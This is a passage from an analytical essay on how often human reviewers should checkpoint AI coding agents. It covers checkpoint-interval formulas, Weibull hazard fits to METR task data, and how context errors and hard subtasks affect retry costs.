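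Making errors visible can save a lot of work when checkpoints are rare. Suppose automatic tests exposed each of the weaker agent's errors immediately. With only a final review, and a fresh start after each error, the job would take 87 hours of agent work instead of 256. With two-hour checkpoints, it would take 19.1 hours instead of 22.6, because an undetected error could waste at most two hours.

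Aupy and colleagues' 2013 paper shows that when errors surface by themselves after a delay, the best interval is Young's, including its factor of two, provided the machine keeps all its saved copies and can trace when the error occurred. The delay adds the same amount of lost time to every error however often the machine saves, so it doesn't affect the choice of interval. The factor disappears only when errors stay hidden until a scheduled check.

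Version-control software, which records successive versions of a project's files, lets a coding agent save its work almost instantly after every change, but a careful human review takes much longer. Frequent saving doesn't make up for infrequent review, because a copy saved after a silent error contains the error. The 2013 paper gives the example of a simulated machine that keeps only its last three copies. When saving took ten minutes, the best interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the risk that an error would go undetected until every clean copy had been replaced was 1 in 2,617 over a ten-day job. When saving took one minute, the best interval fell below 35 minutes, so the three copies covered a much shorter period and the risk rose to about one in two.

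An agent's files take little storage, so a company can keep every version, but the reviewer must still find the last sound one. If they can trace the pricing error to hour five, the agent can restart from the copy made just before it. The average loss then falls back to half a stretch, which would restore Young's factor of two. On supercomputers, keeping extra unverified copies brought little improvement, even when a check took 100 seconds and a save took six, because testing the old copies also took time. A person may do better, since understanding an error often reveals where it began.

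Young's square root also assumes that a save takes much less time than the machine usually runs between failures. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) extends the analysis to longer saves. When saving takes at least twice the average time between failures, Daly's formula sets the interval to that average time, 1/λ, which is the same limit as for perfect reviews. In Daly's simulations, the simple model worked well when failures came once a day but poorly when they came every 15 minutes.

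Human review of a cheap agent is closer to the difficult case. At $50 a review and $5 an hour, one review costs as much as ten hours of agent work, while the weaker agent averages 5.8 hours between fatal errors. The simple formula $\sqrt{r/(a\lambda)}$ gives an interval of 7.6 hours, nearly twice the correct 4.1. Anyone who applied the supercomputer rule to agents would therefore check too rarely, and even more rarely with Young's version, which has an extra factor of two.

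Daly also found that the time needed to restart has no effect on the best interval. This is approximately true for silent errors too, for a similar reason. The number of resets depends mainly on how many errors the agent makes, and only slightly on how often someone checks. The weaker agent needs 3.3 resets on average with two-hour checks and four with four-hour checks. If each reset took the reviewer an extra ten minutes, the two schedules would gain similar amounts of time, about 33 and 40 minutes.

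Engineers still use Young's formula, including for training language models, though they don't always follow it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 graphics processors, found that in two phases of the run the team saved about a third as often as it should have under the formula. This did little harm because failures came only every 56 hours on average, and the lost work amounted to 2% to 3%. The weaker agent makes a fatal error every 5.8 hours on average, so a similar mistake would lose its users much more work.

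### Two comparisons

Two-hour checkpoints raise the agent's success rate from 6.25% to 100% compared with delivering its first attempt unreviewed. A perfect final review with unlimited retries also reaches 100%. Compared with that, the checkpoints save 233 hours of agent work and about five reviews, but they don't change the quality of the finished system.

The higher success rate comes from the retries. If the company dropped the job as soon as a reviewer found an error, the success rate would stay at 6.25% however many checkpoints there were. Two-hour checks would still reduce the average work per attempt from 16 hours to 6.4, because the company could abandon bad attempts early.

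The value of checkpoints depends on what the company would do without them. If it would deliver whatever the agent produced, 15 out of 16 billing systems would be faulty, and checkpoints with retries would prevent all of those failures. If it already has a reliable test of the finished system, checkpoints are worth the cost of the wasted work they prevent. Suppose the final test is automatic and free. Repeating the whole job until it passes costs $1,280 at $5 an hour. Adding a $50 human review at hours four, eight and 12 reduces the total to $460. If agent work cost 50 cents an hour, however, repeating the job would cost $128 and the version with human reviews would cost $316, so a company with a cheap enough agent and a reliable final test would do better without the reviews.

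Full attempts can also run in parallel. With 47 copies of the agent working at once, there is a 95% chance that at least one finishes the job correctly, in the time one attempt takes. Checkpoints within a single job have to happen in order, and the agent may have to wait for each review. A company in a hurry might prefer the copies, although someone or something would have to find a correct result among them.

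### What the formulas assume

A reset has to undo whatever the agent did since the last checkpoint. This assumption is reasonable for files, but not for actions in the outside world. If the billing agent emailed its invoices at hour five, restoring the files at hour six would not recall them. The review has to come before such an action, even if the best interval would place it later.

The reviewer also has to be perfect. A missed error becomes part of the approved work, so later resets return the agent to a state that is already wrong.

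All the figures for repeated attempts depend on retries being independent, meaning that an agent that has just failed a stretch is as likely to succeed on its next attempt as a fresh agent. If the agent has no way of learning that the prices are in cents, the expected number of attempts at that stretch is infinite, with or without checkpoints.

The last assumption, a constant hazard, can be somewhat wrong without making the formulas useless. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the hazard always stays between a lower and an upper limit, whatever has happened so far, the expected cost lies between the values that the formula gives for those limits. Suppose the weaker agent's hazard can vary between half and double its usual value, which means half-lives between eight hours and two hours. The job then takes an expected 19 to 32 hours of agent work with two-hour checks, and 64 to 4,096 hours with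 only a final review. Short intervals therefore improve predictability more when a company is less certain of the hazard.

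## Whether the failure rate really stays constant

The case for equal gaps between checkpoints depends on a constant hazard. If failures were most likely early on, a company would do better to review the first few hours closely and then leave the agent alone. If they became more likely as the work accumulated, it would do better to concentrate its reviews in the later hours.

### The Weibull curve

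Engineers often describe the lifetimes of machine parts with the Weibull curve, which adds one number to the exponential. For an agent with a 50% horizon of H,

$$S(T) = 2^{-(T/H)^{k}}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{k\ln 2}{H}\left(\frac{t}{H}\right)^{k-1}$$

The new number, k, is the hazard shape. When k is 1, the second formula reduces to the constant hazard of Ord's model, ln 2 divided by H. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The hazard for a batch of parts falls in this way if a few have defects that break them within days. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for parts that wear out.

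With a k of 0.6, a billing agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 12% chance of a fatal error in its first hour and, if it reached its sixteenth, a 2.6% chance in that hour. With a constant hazard, the chance would be 4.2% in each. After ten hours without a fatal error, the agent's median remaining run would be about 31 hours, compared with 16 under a constant hazard. All the agents in the table have this 50% horizon.

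| Hazard shape k | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 64-hour tasks | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.002% | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| 1 | 92% | 6% | 14 minutes |
| 0.6 | 82% | 20% | 50 seconds |
| 0.37 | 73% | 31% | 0.6 seconds |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks, so a low k is neither good nor bad in itself.

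### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of mind

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The paradox is that a blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways to correct errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether agents' failure rate similarly drops the longer they keep going.

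The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model and for METR's human testers, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Stronger models had much lower hazards overall, but k had no clear relation to a model's strength. When METR released new data, Hamilton reran the analysis and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had roughly the same overall hazard as people, while people still had the lower k. Hamilton interprets this to mean that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task, and that the risk falls faster for people because someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

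This evidence changed Ord's mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with two parameters always fits at least as well as its special case with one. He also noted that the values of k clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years, so progress had come from reducing the hazard evenly throughout the task. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is what a lower k, closer to that of humans, would produce. Its estimated k was ordinary, which puzzled Ord, though he suspected the mismatch was noise.

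The agreement between models is weaker evidence than Ord took it to be, because the models all attempted the same tasks. Any feature of METR's suite that flattens one model's curve will flatten the others too. The human figure is even less reliable, because METR's testers varied in ability and had a reason to give up early.

Hamilton's values also add less to METR's own curves than they seem to, because they are largely the slopes of those curves converted to k. The Weibull curve was the better fit for seven of the 14 models and the logistic for the other seven, and a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves are nearly identical in the middle. At the 50% horizon, a METR-style curve with slope β falls exactly as steeply as a Weibull curve with a k of 0.72β. Zhao lists slopes of 0.88 to 1.11 for the five strongest models in METR's older data, which correspond to k between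 0.64 and 0.80.

The curves differ on short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve gives. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but he concedes that the data don't favour it. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

METR's note on modelling assumptions gives two reasons to think that the fitted curves are too flat, which would make k too low. The first is occasional failures on very easy tasks, which distorted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6. The second is error in the human completion times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates it uses when nobody has completed the task fall within a factor of four. If some "two-hour" tasks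 really take six hours and others take 40 minutes, the measured success rate will decline more gradually with task length than the true rate does.

METR tried to correct for the timing errors by adding more of them, measuring how the horizons moved, and extrapolating backwards. For Claude Opus 4.6, this cut the Weibull estimate of the 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. These changes raise the implied k from about 0.5 to about 0.66, though METR warns that the method is very uncertain. Correcting for either the timing errors or the easy failures alone doesn't seem enough to bring k up to 1, so METR's average curve probably does fall more gradually than an exponential.

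### A mixture of constant hazards

The average curve can be gradual even if no task has a falling hazard. Ord noted in a footnote to his original 2025 essay that if some tasks are riskier per hour than others, averaging their exponential curves produces a curve whose hazard falls.

At a hypothetical company, half of the jobs are hard for its agent, with a half-life of two hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours. The mix is the same among short and long jobs, and the hazard stays constant within each job.

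| Job length | Success, hard jobs | Success, easy jobs | Success, all jobs | Hazard per hour, averaged over jobs still sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 95.8% | 72.9% | 13.3% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 91.7% | 58.4% | 9.1% |
| 8 hours | 6.3% | 84.1% | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 70.7% | 35.6% | 2.3% |
| 32 hours | about 0% | 50% | 25% | 2.2% |

The average hazard falls from 18% per hour to about 2%, because the hard jobs fail first and leave mostly easy ones among the survivors. A Weibull curve through the success rates at two and 16 hours has a k of 0.57, close to the value around which Ord saw the models cluster. The agent doesn't become more reliable during any job, though anyone who read the curve as Hamilton read METR's data would conclude that it does. Similarly, the failure rate in the batch of machine parts falls because the defective ones break early, even though no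 part gets stronger with age.

METR's tasks do differ in this way. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how hard each task is for AI separately from how long it takes people. A sizeable share of tasks were as hard as typical tasks 22 times their length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at under one minute for tasks picked at random. The gap comes entirely from averaging over easy and hard tasks.

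People at METR disputed the size of the gap. They said METR's curve already averages over tasks of each length, and Moss withdrew a claim that it did not. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems, whereas Moss found much shorter ones. The statistician thought Moss had probably counted errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans as differences in difficulty. The mixture argument requires only that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, which nobody in the exchange doubted.

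### What a success curve can rule out

Mixing tasks can flatten the average curve but can't make it steeper. Zhao uses this fact to work out which hazard shapes are compatible with a given curve. In Zhao's model, every task has the same shape k and its own multiplier Z on the hazard, so that the agent completes a task of length t with probability

$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/s)^{k}}$$

where s sets the time scale. The spread of Z is the task heterogeneity.

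With a constant hazard (k = 1), halving the length of a task cuts its chance of failure by half at most. A 10% chance becomes 5.1%, and a 90% chance becomes 68%. Because this limit applies to each task, it also applies to the average failure rate over any mixture of tasks. For other values of k, halving the length divides the chance of failure by at most $2^{k}$. If an agent's average failure rate dropped to a third whenever tasks became half as long, k would have to be at least 1.58. A smaller drop would imply a lower minimum for k but no maximum, because a wide enough spread of difficulty can weaken the effect of length on the average failure rate by any amount.

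When a Weibull curve describes the average across tasks, the k within individual tasks can be equal to or higher than the fitted value, so Hamilton's 0.6 is a lower bound. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards (k = 1) and widely varying difficulty, and a single Weibull curve fitted to the results gave a k of 0.53.

For a METR-style curve, the lower bound on k is the slope β. The slope exceeds 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, the hazard must then rise within tasks. By this rule, Holmes and Schmitt's results on Project Euler, where the ratio was typically about a half, would require k to be at least 2. Zhao found slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data but only 1 of 20 in the newer data.

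These lower bounds on k are unreliable because they depend on the choice of fitted curve. A METR-style curve with a slope of 1.1 implies a k of at least 1.1, but a Weibull curve that matches it around the 50% horizon has a k of 0.79, which would permit a falling hazard. The bound comes from how quickly failures disappear as tasks become very short, where METR's note shows that a few odd failures can distort the fit.

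### Two attempts at the same task

Repeated runs avoid the mixture, since two runs of one task face the same difficulty. If the hazard falls during a task, an agent is more likely to do one eight-hour task correctly than to do a four-hour task correctly twice, because the second half of the eight-hour task is safer than the first. If the hazard rises, the two short successes are more likely, and if it is constant, the chances are equal.

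Zhao proves that this comparison still works after averaging over tasks of different difficulty, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. Two independent runs of a task both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent in Zhao's formula, which has the same effect as making the task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaged over all tasks of length t,

$$\Pr(\text{two runs both succeed}) = S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

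In the example of hard and easy jobs, two runs of a four-hour job both succeed 6.25% of the time if the job is hard and 84.1% of the time if it is easy. The average is 45.2%, the same as the success rate for a single run of an eight-hour job. The factor is therefore two, so k is 1. This is the correct value, whereas the Weibull fit gave 0.57.

The more often runs agree, the higher k must be. If two runs of the same task always ended the same way, the chance of two successes would equal the chance of one, the factor would be one, and k would be infinite. Each task would then have its own sharp limit, and the agent would always succeed below it and always fail above it. The average curve would be gradual only because the limits differ between tasks.

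The differences to detect are small in practice. On tasks as long as the 50% horizon, with a METR-style slope of 0.8, two runs both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2.

### What METR's runs show

METR has published the results of individual runs in two releases. The older covers models up to November 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the newer adds longer tasks and drops some flawed ones. Zhao applied the two-run method to both, using 41,629 runs on 170 tasks from the older release and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks from the newer. The releases share 155 tasks, so the newer one is only partly a fresh test.

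No model's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1 in either release, under any choice of tasks and runs that Zhao tried. Zhao treats this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one. But for many of the strongest models (those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes), the interval lay entirely above 1, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

| Runs and tasks included | Older release, models with k above 1 | Newer release, models with k above 1 |
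|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed against the clock | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

A batch is a group of runs that METR started at about the same time. Runs in the same batch may have similar results for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a fault in the shared computer system, and this would raise the estimate of k. Using only pairs of runs from different batches avoids the problem. The estimate for GPT-5 from those pairs was 3.3 in the older release (interval 1.9 to 8.1) and 2.2 in the newer one (interval 1.2 to 4.4). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.8, with an interval that just included 1.

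Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao cites, measured the same effect differently. If the hazard were constant, the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's data it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6. Both analyses use the same runs, so the result confirms Zhao's arithmetic more than Zhao's conclusion.

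The bottom two rows of the table are the main reason for doubt. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, which explains some of the change, but the estimates also shift. In the newer release, the median k across models was about 1.5 for the whole suite but lower for each of its two parts, at about 1.3 for tasks that people had been timed completing and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times. The three medians came from somewhat different sets of models.

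One possible explanation is that most of METR's longest tasks have estimated times and most of the short ones don't, so the mix changes with length. Zhao shows that such a change can push the estimate of k in either direction. Errors in the human times could also matter, though ordinary errors would make a rising hazard harder to find. Zhao suggests both explanations but doesn't establish either. Until someone does, the three-out-of-five result for the newer release is at most a hint.

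Other assumptions are just as hard to verify. The mix of difficulty has to be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not have depended on how they went. Runs of the same task also have to be independent given the task's difficulty. Zhao found no sign that runs in the same batch agreed more than runs in different batches, but the test would usually have missed a correlation of 0.1. In the newer release, only a correlation of at least 0.26 would move any of the strongest models' estimates to a constant hazard.

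### Whether a long task is a short one continued

The most important assumption, which Hamilton and Ord also rely on, is that an eight-hour task behaves like a four-hour task that continues for another four hours. METR's data can't show whether this is true.

Comparing short tasks with long ones may not show how the hazard changes during a single run. METR's eight-hour job of rewriting a trading program to run on a graphics processor needs rarer skills from the first minute than its 56-minute data-conversion script does. If METR's longer tasks are generally more demanding in this way, failures will increase faster than human time does, and Zhao's method will return a k above 1 even if the hazard is constant during every run. The opposite problem appears in Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If that described single runs, agents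 would almost stop failing after two minutes and start again after half an hour. The choice of tasks in the suite is a more likely cause.

Even if the assumption holds, a high k need not mean that an agent's errors compound. If some subtasks are beyond the agent, as in Sourbut's theory, the hazard in any particular task is zero until the agent reaches one of them, and then failure is certain. Every run of that task ends the same way, so the two-run method would give an infinite k. But a company that doesn't know where an impossible subtask lies still faces a constant hazard, because the risk it sees is the same at every step.

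A company's estimate of the hazard can also fall while the job's own hazard stays constant. In the example of hard and easy jobs, a company that can't tell which kind it has should start with an estimate of 18% per hour and lower it to 4.4% if the work is still sound at hour eight, because a job that has gone well for that long is probably easy. A falling average curve is useful to such a company, as long as it doesn't take the decline as a sign that the agent improves with practice. A company that already knows the job is hard should expect no decline.

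Mahendrakar (2026), in *Three hazards under one horizon*, similarly argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to the paper's full title, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast at high reliability depends on it. Zhao reports that Mahendrakar wants evaluators to publish how success over repeated attempts varies from task to task.

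METR's existing runs can show that success declines gradually with task length and that runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, but not whether the sixteenth hour of a job is safer or more dangerous than the first. More runs of the same kind would narrow Zhao's intervals without answering that question. Answering it requires testing the same task at several lengths, with many runs at each. For example, an evaluator could stop the billing job at hours 2, 4, 8 and 16 and check whether the work so far was sound.

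The shape of the hazard may also vary between agents, and a single k may not capture it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded the hazard turn by turn in a toy task where the model had to keep waiting instead of eating a treat. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, concentrated in the first two or three minutes for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and high both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B. A Weibull curve can't represent that last pattern, because its hazard can't fall and then rise.

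The hard part of such an experiment on a 16-hour job is judging half-finished work, which reviewers also do at checkpoints. A company could measure its own agent's hazard within a task by recording when each error arose, as well as when the reviewer found it.

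## What a reset achieves when failures are not independent

In the formulas for perfect reviews, every attempt at a stretch of work has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. A reset can lower that chance if the agent loses what it had learned about the job, or if traces of the failed attempt remain in its context. Some stretches are also so hard for the agent that it fails nearly every time, even after a clean reset.

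### Starting cold

A language model has no memory of a job beyond its context, the text it reads before each step. For the billing agent, the context includes the instructions, its earlier actions, the output of its commands and any notes it has written. If Hamilton is right that the hazard falls as an agent works, the improvement probably comes from that text. After ten hours, the context contains facts about the old database that a new agent would have to rediscover.

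Suppose the company divides a job of length T into n equal stretches and the agent starts each one cold, with an empty context and the high hazard of a first hour. A Weibull curve with scale s gives a success rate of $e^{-(T/s)^k}$ for the unbroken job. The chance of getting through all n stretches without an error is

$$\left(e^{-(T/ns)^k}\right)^n = e^{-n^{1-k}\,(T/s)^k}$$

When k is 1, the factor $n^{1-k}$ is 1 and splitting makes no difference. When k is below 1, the factor is larger than 1 and splitting lowers the success rate, because the agent goes through the hours when it is most likely to fail n times instead of once. The table applies this to the weaker agent, whose 50% horizon is four hours, on the 16-hour job with no review.

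| Hazard shape k | One unbroken run | Four cold starts | Eight cold starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 6% | 14% |

The top row seems to be evidence against dividing long jobs at all. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a k of 0.7 has a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour project alone. If ten such agents each do a 16-hour piece from a cold start, the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6%. If all ten attempt the whole project instead, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%.

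But this comparison gives a reviewer only to the whole-project attempts, where somebody has to pick the successful one out of ten. A person who can do that could probably check the pieces too. With a perfect check on each 16-hour piece, the project takes an average of 231 hours of agent work, compared with 997 hours for repeating the whole project until it passes. Cold starts do harm when nobody checks the pieces or when the checks are poor.

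Reviewers must catch enough errors to make up for the failures that cold starts add. Suppose they check the weaker agent's work at hours four, eight and 12, the agent starts cold after each checkpoint, and nobody checks the last stretch. Any error a reviewer misses stays in the work. With a k of 0.6, reviewers have to catch about 65% of the faulty stretches to match the 20% success rate of an unbroken run. With a checkpoint every two hours, they have to catch about 70%.

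Perfect reviewers do better than that, but they save less when the hazard falls over time. The next table uses the same k of 0.6 and the earlier prices of $5 for an hour's worth of agent work and $50 for a review. The last row assumes that the agent starts each stretch, including retries, at the lower hazard it had already reached.

| Schedule | Agent work | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
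| Final review only | 78.6 hours | 4.9 | $639 |
| Check every 4 hours, agent starts cold | 32 hours | 8 | $560 |
| Check every 4 hours, agent keeps its context | 24.2 hours | 6.1 | $424 |

Under a constant hazard, checking every four hours instead of only at the end saved $1,520 on this job. Here it saves $79 if the agent restarts without its context and $215 if it keeps it. The saving is smaller mostly because the unbroken run succeeds three times as often as it did under a constant hazard. A company can get the $215 saving by storing the agent's context and files at each checkpoint and restoring both.

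However, cold starts do not lower the success rate if the hazard only appears to fall because some jobs are harder than others. In the earlier example of hard and easy jobs, with half-lives of two and 32 hours, the agent completed 73% of two-hour jobs and 45% of eight-hour jobs. Someone who thought the average curve showed the hazard falling within each job would predict that four cold two-hour stretches succeed 28% of the time, which is 73% to the fourth power. The true figure is still 45%, because a hard job is equally hard in every stretch and the agent had gained no advantage to lose in a cold start.

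METR's success curves can't distinguish between the two explanations, but Zhao's estimates from repeated runs somewhat favor a constant or rising hazard. If the hazard rises, cold starts raise the success rate even if nobody reviews the work, as the bottom row of the first table shows. An agent's hazard could rise if its context fills up with old output and its own mistakes over a long job.

### Mistakes that stay in the context

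Agents' mistakes come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,518 runs on software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics tasks. In the first two kinds of task, every step was labeled right or wrong. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake.

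These figures look like the result of errors causing more errors, but a few hopeless runs could produce nearly the same pattern. Suppose 5% of all steps come from runs in which the agent gets 60% of its steps wrong, it gets 1.8% wrong in all other runs, and no error affects another. A wrong step would then follow a wrong step 39% of the time and a correct step 3.0% of the time, which almost matches the software engineering data. A reset would help if errors cause one another, but not if the task is too hard for the agent.

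To tell the difference, researchers have to insert the mistakes deliberately. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that requires almost no skill. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so that an old error was not counted again.

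All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

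Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further when the history contained errors, and more so as the share of errors increased. Increasing model size did not prevent this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

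Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not have this weakness. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were about as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may start each turn afresh because they no longer see their earlier working. Telling models to check their previous answers was much less effective. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes while checking.

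Most agents now run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning in this narrow sense may be a shrinking problem, but the evidence for that comes from one family of models doing sums. The researchers also read records of failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. An agent can also repeat a mistake for a more ordinary reason, such as relying on an incorrect note that prices are in dollars.

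A reset that restores the files but leaves the failed attempt in the context could therefore make the next attempt worse. Suppose a visible failure doubles the weaker agent's hazard. The agent completes a two-hour stretch 71% of the time on its first attempt and 50% of the time on a retry. If further failures don't raise the hazard again, the 16-hour job takes 25.4 hours of work with perfect two-hour checks, a tolerable increase from the 22.6 hours it takes if retries are independent. But if every further failure doubles the hazard again, the chance of success drops to 25%, 6% and 0.4% on the next three attempts. The agent then has a 10% chance of never completing a given stretch, and a 58% chance of getting stuck somewhere in the job, even if the company clears away old failures at every approved checkpoint.

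The doubling is a hypothetical figure. The company can easily remedy the problem by restoring the context from the last checkpoint along with the files, so that the agent never sees the failed attempt.

Clearing more than that can do harm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* compares full and shortened contexts in its 10,664 runs of nine mostly older models on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. With the shortened context, the model saw only a carried-over record of the current state and its most recent turns. Each doubling of the number of steps then halved the odds of success, compared with a cut of about a third when the model had the full history. The paper attributes the larger drop to the loss of earlier reasoning that the model still needed.

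Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result when they let a model see only its last few turns. The model kept going for longer, and it did better with shorter windows. This is probably because their task was adding up numbers, which requires only the latest total, and that total was always in view. A billing system depends on decisions made many hours earlier, so it is closer to the tasks where a shorter context hurt performance. For such a job, the company should remove the failed attempt from the context and keep the rest.

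*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and describes this as a rising hazard. The figures don't establish that, because they include steps taken after the first error, from which the models rarely recovered. Even if the chance of a first error never changed, more runs would already have gone wrong by the last third, so average accuracy would still fall. This explanation is also more consistent with the paper's main result, that a constant failure rate per step usually fitted best.

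Sometimes a company can't remove the failed attempt, perhaps because useful work came after it, and has to add a correction instead. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a correction lasts. Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed 400 records one at a time with reasoning switched off and began each answer with a count of the records so far. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers, at about step 100, so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the last correct count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

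A harder version put a block of irrelevant text before every message, which made the model miscount in 15 of 20 runs. A correct reminder before every message prevented all of these errors, while filler text of the same length did not. Serval also tried a single reminder, given just after the first error. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count, one returned to it only briefly, four recovered but later went wrong again, and four stayed correct to the end. The last run had too few steps left to judge.

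Counting is a trivial task, and the model was small and not reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Serval's reminders were also always right, which a reviewer's may not be. But the experiment suggests a way to correct the billing agent. The reviewer should put "prices are in cents" in the standing instructions, which the agent reads before every step, and delete the line in its notes that says dollars. If the reviewer only makes a remark in the conversation at hour six, the agent may follow its own earlier statements instead. The correction should also be short, since irrelevant text, and even repeating the task's rules, led to miscounts.

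### Stretches that fail every time

A clean context does not help an agent that lacks the ability or the information to do the work. METR's repeated runs suggest that this is common, since runs of the same task have the same outcome far more often than independent runs would. The model that Nguyen and Fithian prefer gives less weight to tasks with many runs, because most repeats add little information. Likewise, a company that retries a failed task will often see it fail again.

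Zhao's model can estimate how often a retry succeeds after a failure. For a task as long as the agent's 50% horizon, and a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.8, 50% of retries would succeed if failures were independent. If the hazard were constant within tasks, and tasks varied as much as the curve would then imply, 27% would succeed. With a k of 2, which is near Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer data, 14% would succeed.

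These are fresh attempts at whole tasks. Retrying one stretch from a saved state may work even less often, because the agent sees exactly the same text as before. Zhao mentions near-deterministic output as one reason runs might agree. A near-deterministic model gives almost the same response each time it gets the same input, so an agent using one would tend to repeat its mistake after every reset.

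Variation in difficulty also makes the average success rate a bad guide to cost. The weaker agent completes half of its four-hour stretches, so the independent model gives an average of two attempts per stretch. Now suppose that half the stretches are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is still 50%, but the average number of attempts is

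$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 5.6$$

A 16-hour job with two easy stretches and two hard ones takes 89 hours of agent work and 22 reviews, compared with 32 hours and eight reviews if every stretch had even odds of success. The total cost rises from $560 to $1,556, almost what a professional would charge to do the job. The two hard stretches account for nearly all of that cost because they take 20 of the 22 attempts.

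More extreme mixtures require far more attempts. If the chances were 99% and 1%, the average success rate would again be 50%, but a stretch would take 50.5 attempts on average. A company that plans its budget from a 50% horizon alone cannot tell which of these mixtures it will face.

The first failure is strong evidence that a stretch is hard. Before the agent starts, the stretch is equally likely to be easy or hard. If the agent fails, there is a 90% chance that the stretch is hard, and the chance that a retry succeeds drops from 50% to 18%. After a second failure, that chance is 11%. If every stretch really had even odds of success, the chance would stay at 50% however many times the agent had failed.

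### Choosing between a retry and a correction

Each attempt at a four-hour stretch costs $70, $20 for agent work and $50 for the review. Suppose the reviewer can also spend an hour, at $100, working out what went wrong and explaining it to the agent, which then succeeds 90% of the time. After a first failure, finishing the stretch this way costs $178 on average.

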